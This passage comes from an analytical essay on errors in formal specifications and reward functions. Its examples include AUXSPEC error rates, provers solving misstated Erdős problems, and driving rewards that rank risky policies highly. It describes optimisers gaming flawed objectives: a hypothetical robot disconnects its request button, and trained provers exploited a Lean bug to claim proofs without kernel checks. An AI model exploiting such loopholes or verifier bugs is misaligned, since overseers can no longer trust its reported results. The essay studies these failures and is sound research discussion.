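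A language model might flag the flat battery anyway, because its training text includes a great deal about what people want from machines. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* distinguishes a verdict based on a written description of the intended behaviour from one based only on what is implicit in a model's weights. People can audit only the written description. A model's general knowledge could reveal some intent errors that every comparison with the requirement misses, but a person would still need to judge what the model flags.

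### Three hundred specifications with test cases

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors remain in specifications that have passed several automatic checks. They used language models to write Lean specifications for programming exercises from the practice website LeetCode. Each specification states which inputs are valid and gives the condition for a correct output in two forms, one declarative and one executable. For "return the largest number in the list", the declarative form could require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. The executable form is a function that computes whether a given result meets that condition, which makes it possible to run tests.

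The tests included correct outputs, which the specification had to accept, and incorrect outputs and invalid inputs, which it had to reject. They could therefore expose specifications that were too weak or too strong. The models had up to 18 rounds to repair a draft. The software accepted a specification only if it compiled, passed every test and satisfied AI judges. Of the 3,109 exercises, 3,037 produced an accepted specification.

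The team then tried to prove that each specification's declarative and executable versions agree on all valid inputs. These attempts revealed errors in 31 of the 3,037 specifications, or 1.0%. Separately, a researcher on the team with Lean experience compared 300 of the specifications with the original exercises without AI help, and recorded an error only when they had both a test case that exposed it and a working correction.

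| How the error came to light | Wrong specifications |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Human review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |
| Total | 14 of 300 (4.7%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the 4.7% is about 3% to 8%. In the nine cases that only the reviewer found, Lean had already accepted a proof that the two versions agreed. They agreed because both contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise. The software had derived the executable version from the declarative one, so it was not an independent specification.

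The reviewer missed two errors that the proof attempts exposed. One specification was meant to say that for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is. Lean grouped the symbols differently and parsed it as "(if i is below n, then A) exactly when B". The text looks right, but the statement rejected every output. Testing should easily reveal an error like that, but the tests ran only the executable version, which did not contain it.

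The reviewer found three of the five errors that proof attempts exposed. If the reviewer found the same share (60%) of all the errors, about 20 specifications were wrong rather than 14, but five cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The 4.7% falls within the 1% to 5% range for spreadsheets, but it is the share of whole specifications that still had errors after tests, repairs and AI judges had removed most errors. The spreadsheet figures are error rates per cell, in work that few people had tested.

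Two reviewers also examined 100 specifications written by models that the team had trained for the task. All 100 had passed the same automatic tests and judges. Ten were wrong, and all ten left out a restriction on valid inputs, such as a permitted range. Random tests missed these omissions because they rarely reached the boundary of the missing restriction.

Each LeetCode exercise had a reference solution and a text that defined what was wanted, both of which an AI system's objective usually lacks. The reference solution was a working program that supplied the correct output for every test input. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) likewise relies on an outside oracle to supply correct outputs before it can test a specification. Because the text defined what was wanted, intent errors could not occur, just as they could not in Panko's experiments.

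Nobody has a reference robot that behaves correctly in every situation. A team could ask people to label traces as acceptable or unacceptable and use the labeled traces as test cases. These tests would expose the robot's missing requirement only if somebody had thought of a trace in which it reaches the dock and leaves again.

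## What a wrong specification costs when a system optimises for it

An error in a specification does no harm until the system does something that the formula allows and its author would not, or avoids something that its author wanted. The expected harm from one possible error is therefore a product of three numbers:

expected harm = e × r × h.

Here e is the chance that the specification contains the error, r is the chance, given the error, that the system reaches a trace on which the formula and the intention differ, and h is the average harm when that happens. Error rates for spreadsheets, code and formulas are all estimates of e.

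In a spreadsheet, r is often small. A formula for late fees may be wrong only for invoices over a year old, and the company may never have one. The wrong cell may feed a total that nobody reads, or produce a figure so odd that someone corrects it. The people who send the invoices don't know the error exists, so they don't time the invoices to trigger it.

Suppose 2% of formulas are wrong, a wrong formula spoils a decision 1% of the time, and a spoiled decision costs $5,000. The expected cost is $1 per formula. If a wrong formula spoils a decision every time, the expected cost rises to $100 per formula, even though the error rate is still 2%.

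### How search raises the chance

A planner or learning agent compares many plans and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits an error in the formula. A system that picks a single plan at random exploits the error 0.01% of the time. A system that examines 100,000 random plans has a 1 − 0.9999^100,000 chance of finding at least one that exploits it, which is over 99.99%.

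The system also has to prefer the unintended plan to the others. If the author forgot G ¬hazard and the quickest route crosses a hazard, a robot with a tight deadline will take it. If all the hazards are far from its route, the missing clause makes no difference. When an intended and an unintended plan score the same, the choice depends on details of the algorithm that nobody selected with safety in mind.

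An error is therefore most dangerous when exploiting it makes the task easier. Errors that weaken a specification often have this effect, because they let the system choose from more traces.

### Serving requests by preventing them

Suppose a robot fetches parts from a storeroom when people press a button, and its specification is G(request → F served), "every request is eventually served". On each trip, the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down permanently, and people keep pressing the button if it does. A run normally includes 1,000 requests. An optimal policy maximises the probability that the formula is true, so the robot should make as few trips as possible.

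| What the robot does | Trips | Chance that the formula is true |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every request | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| Waits for 100 requests, then makes one delivery | 10 | 99.9% |
| Disconnects the button before anyone presses it | 1 | 99.99% |

The second policy works because the formula only requires "served" to be true at some point after each request, so one delivery can count for a hundred people. The third policy makes the formula vacuously true. The ranking is the reverse of what people want, and the gap widens over longer runs. Over 10,000 requests, the robot that answers each one has a 37% chance of satisfying the formula, while the robot that disconnects the button still has a 99.99% chance. More reliable hardware would narrow the gap but not change the order.

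The obvious repairs have their own problems. Adding GF request, so that requests must keep coming, makes the robot responsible for something people control, and it could satisfy the clause by pressing the button itself. Forbidding it to touch the button would still let it lock the door of the room where the button is. Numbering the requests, so that each needs its own delivery, rules out the second policy but not the third. The best repair is probably to let "request" mean that a person needs a part, whether or not a button registers it, but then the labelling function has to detect what people need.

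### Erdős Problem 124

Automated theorem provers provide the clearest real examples, because a prover looks for any proof of the statement it receives. The best-known example involves Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran it on several open problems from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev says he started the program on a Friday night in November 2025 and woke up to an email announcing a solution to Problem 124.

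The problem is about sums of distinct powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and use each power of each base at most once. In order, the available numbers are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, ….

Each number in this list is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so by Brown's criterion every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. The same argument works for any set of bases d whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. A harder problem is whether all sufficiently large numbers are still sums when the smallest powers, such as the three 1s, are left out. Without the 1s, the list starts at 3, so the criterion no longer applies.

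Erdős and three co-authors posed the harder version in 1996, and according to Alexeev it still appears to be open. Erdős restated the problem with different hypotheses in two collections published in 1997, and 28 years later Aristotle solved this easier version within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that no one noticed the consequence until Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem.

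It is less certain whether Erdős made a mistake. Alexeev thinks he probably intended a different formulation. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, discussed the same possibility in Nguyễn's (2025) thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, but called it "pure speculation". He noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. He also doubted that many people had thought seriously about the easier version, so the solution was less hard to find than the 28 years suggest.

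According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement initially had a second flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof relied only on the first flaw. The harm was small, since it required only a correction to the website and some qualifications to the announcement.

### Solutions to the wrong problem

A larger study shows how strongly a search can favour faulty statements. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that the website then listed as open. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical English, and its own verifier picked out 212 as possibly correct. Human mathematicians could settle 200 of these:

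| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct solutions, 79% were for the wrong problem, but this doesn't mean that 79% of the 700 problems were faulty. If a quarter of the problems (175) had an unintended reading, Aletheia solved 50 of those (29%) and 13 of the other 525 (2.5%), so it was more than eleven times as likely to solve a problem with an unintended reading. If half of the problems had one, it was still about four times as likely.

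Some of the faults were in the website's text or in Erdős's own writing, but most arose because Aletheia had not received the website's list of conventions and used a different valid meaning of a technical term. The study therefore measures loosely worded English more than faulty formulas. In Lean, the statement fixes what each term means, so the prover can't use a different meaning.

*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of Lean conjectures taken from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, provides contrary evidence on formal statements. It warns that misformalised conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correct ones, but reports that human reviewers found no misformalisation among 44 conjectures from the encyclopedia that an earlier system had resolved. With 0 out of 44, the true share of misformalised conjectures among those resolved could be as high as about 7%, but is very unlikely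 to be near 79%. Search seems to do little damage when the statements are simple and mostly right, because a low e keeps the product low even if r is close to 1.

### Learning agents and temporal logic

No published experiment seems to have counted how often reinforcement-learning agents satisfy a temporal logic task in an unintended way. This may be partly because of how agents are usually evaluated. Benchmarks such as that of Guo and colleagues score an agent by the probability that its traces satisfy the formula, so a robot that disconnects the button counts as a success. To find the problem, someone would have to watch the runs and compare them with what the specification's author wanted.

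In Bacchiani's frozen lake, the agent can satisfy a clause vacuously by taking a route on which the clause's trigger never occurs. This shows that an agent can have the opportunity to exploit a wrong specification. The controllers that satisfy their specifications by breaking an assumption about the environment come closer to actually doing so, but synthesis software constructs them from a model, without any learning.

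Provers trained by reinforcement learning offer some indirect evidence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without producing a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The researchers conclude that trained provers will exploit any loophole in verification that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak support for such a general claim, since a prover could find the command by chance, even if training had not favoured it. The bug was also in the checking software, and the statements being proved may have been correct.

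### When the objective is a number

Researchers have studied mistakes in numerical rewards more thoroughly. A reward function assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and the next state. The return is the sum of these numbers over a run, and the agent tries to maximise the expected return. A formula is a special case in which the return is 1 if the finished trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected return is the probability of satisfaction.

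The author of a formula has to choose operators and propositions. The author of a reward also has to choose sizes, such as how many successful trips make up for one crash. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes on a share c of its trips and arrives on the rest, its expected return is

(1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c.

This scores higher than staying parked whenever c is below 1/11, or about 9%. The reward function therefore ranks a car that crashes on one trip in twelve, which few people would get into, above a parked one.

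Replacing the reward with a formula doesn't remove the problem. If the car maximises the probability of F arrived ∧ G ¬crash, a parked car scores zero because it never arrives, so a car that crashes on half its trips and completes the rest scores higher. With a reward, the designer can at least increase the penalty for crashing, but with a formula they have to treat safety separately, for instance by capping the probability of a crash and then maximising the probability of arrival.

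Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used break-even points like this as one of eight checks on published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. The first three checks ask whether:

- the reward includes hints about how to drive, without a good argument that the hints are safe;
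- it ranks two drives differently from the way people agree they should be ranked;
- it accepts more risk than people would.

Most of the reward functions failed the tests in these three checks, and in some tests all of them failed.

Adding hints to a reward is called reward shaping, and at least 13 of the 19 publications did it. Designers are tempted to add hints because the result of a drive comes at the end, so the learner gets little feedback before then. The hints included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for passing other vehicles. One hint penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

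These failure rates are far above the 1% to 5% for spreadsheet cells, but they count whole reward functions, and about half of the finished spreadsheets in Panko's laboratory studies also contained an error. Several of the checks involve judgement, and failing one doesn't show that a trained car drove badly. The publications also describe research, not cars on sale. Still, the authors were specialists writing for leading venues.

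All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) trained agents with different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A reward that looks right after trial and error may only suit the algorithm its designer used.

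They then asked 30 expert practitioners to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could, as judged by a measure of task performance. The experts overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings in 68% of cases (apparently slightly fewer than 30 cases, since 68% of 30 is not a whole number). A majority also wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task.

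Booth and colleagues trace the second problem to experts judging how good each action is in each state, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for docking, which ends the run, 1 point for each step it spends next to the dock, and nothing elsewhere. Each number looks reasonable, because docked is better than nearby and nearby is better than far away. But a robot that waits next to the dock for 200 steps earns 200 points, and one that docks immediately earns 10.

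Someone writing an LTL formula can't make this mistake, because they never assign points to states. They can make a similar one, though, by checking each clause separately and missing what the clauses allow together. The experiment also gives some evidence about how much testing helps. Greenman's participants were not supposed to run their formulas, but these experts could train an agent and see how it performed, and most of them still got the reward wrong.

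### How optimisation can reduce the risk

A search that exploits errors can also expose them while they are easy to fix. Alexeev gives two examples. The Lean version of Problem 480 required m to be nonzero instead of n, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on the mix-up. For Problem 56, mathematicians already had a counterexample with a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers as small as 2, which revealed that the problem was missing a hypothesis. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures also use provers this way. In terms of the product, a high r during testing reduces e before anyone uses the specification.

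Designers can also deliberately look for situations that expose flaws in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents software that suggests new driving environments to the person writing a reward. In tests with a simulated designer and six starting environments, the software's suggestions led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one of the most useful environments, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a failure that a designer testing only heavy traffic would have missed.

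Simulation can expose an error only if the simulated world contains whatever the system would exploit. The programmer of a storeroom simulator has little reason to include a button that comes off the wall, so the robot would learn to serve requests in the simulator and might discover at work that it could remove the button instead. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem. Designers check that a reward works in the scenarios they have in mind, but agents later meet others, such as a new type of terrain. The paper proposes that the agent treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and act cautiously where that evidence is weak. An agent that instead maximises the probability of satisfying a formula treats the formula as correct in every situation.

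Hard constraints may also fail more visibly than rewards. When a run violates a constraint, the engineers can find the clause and the state where it happened. They learn much less from a return of 87 when they expected 92. This advantage applies only to constraints that someone wrote down, since a missing clause produces no violation to find.

Some errors only make a system too cautious. Of the 14 unfaithful statements that Firsching and colleagues found in a set of 100, three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. For a prover that exploits errors to get easier proofs, the relevant error rate in that set is 2% or 3% rather than 14%. In miniF2F, by contrast, most of the errors made problems easier.

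The only loss from a specification that is too strong is usually time or usefulness, so h is usually small. An exception is a car that must always stay in its lane, which satisfies its specification by not swerving when a cyclist falls in front of it.
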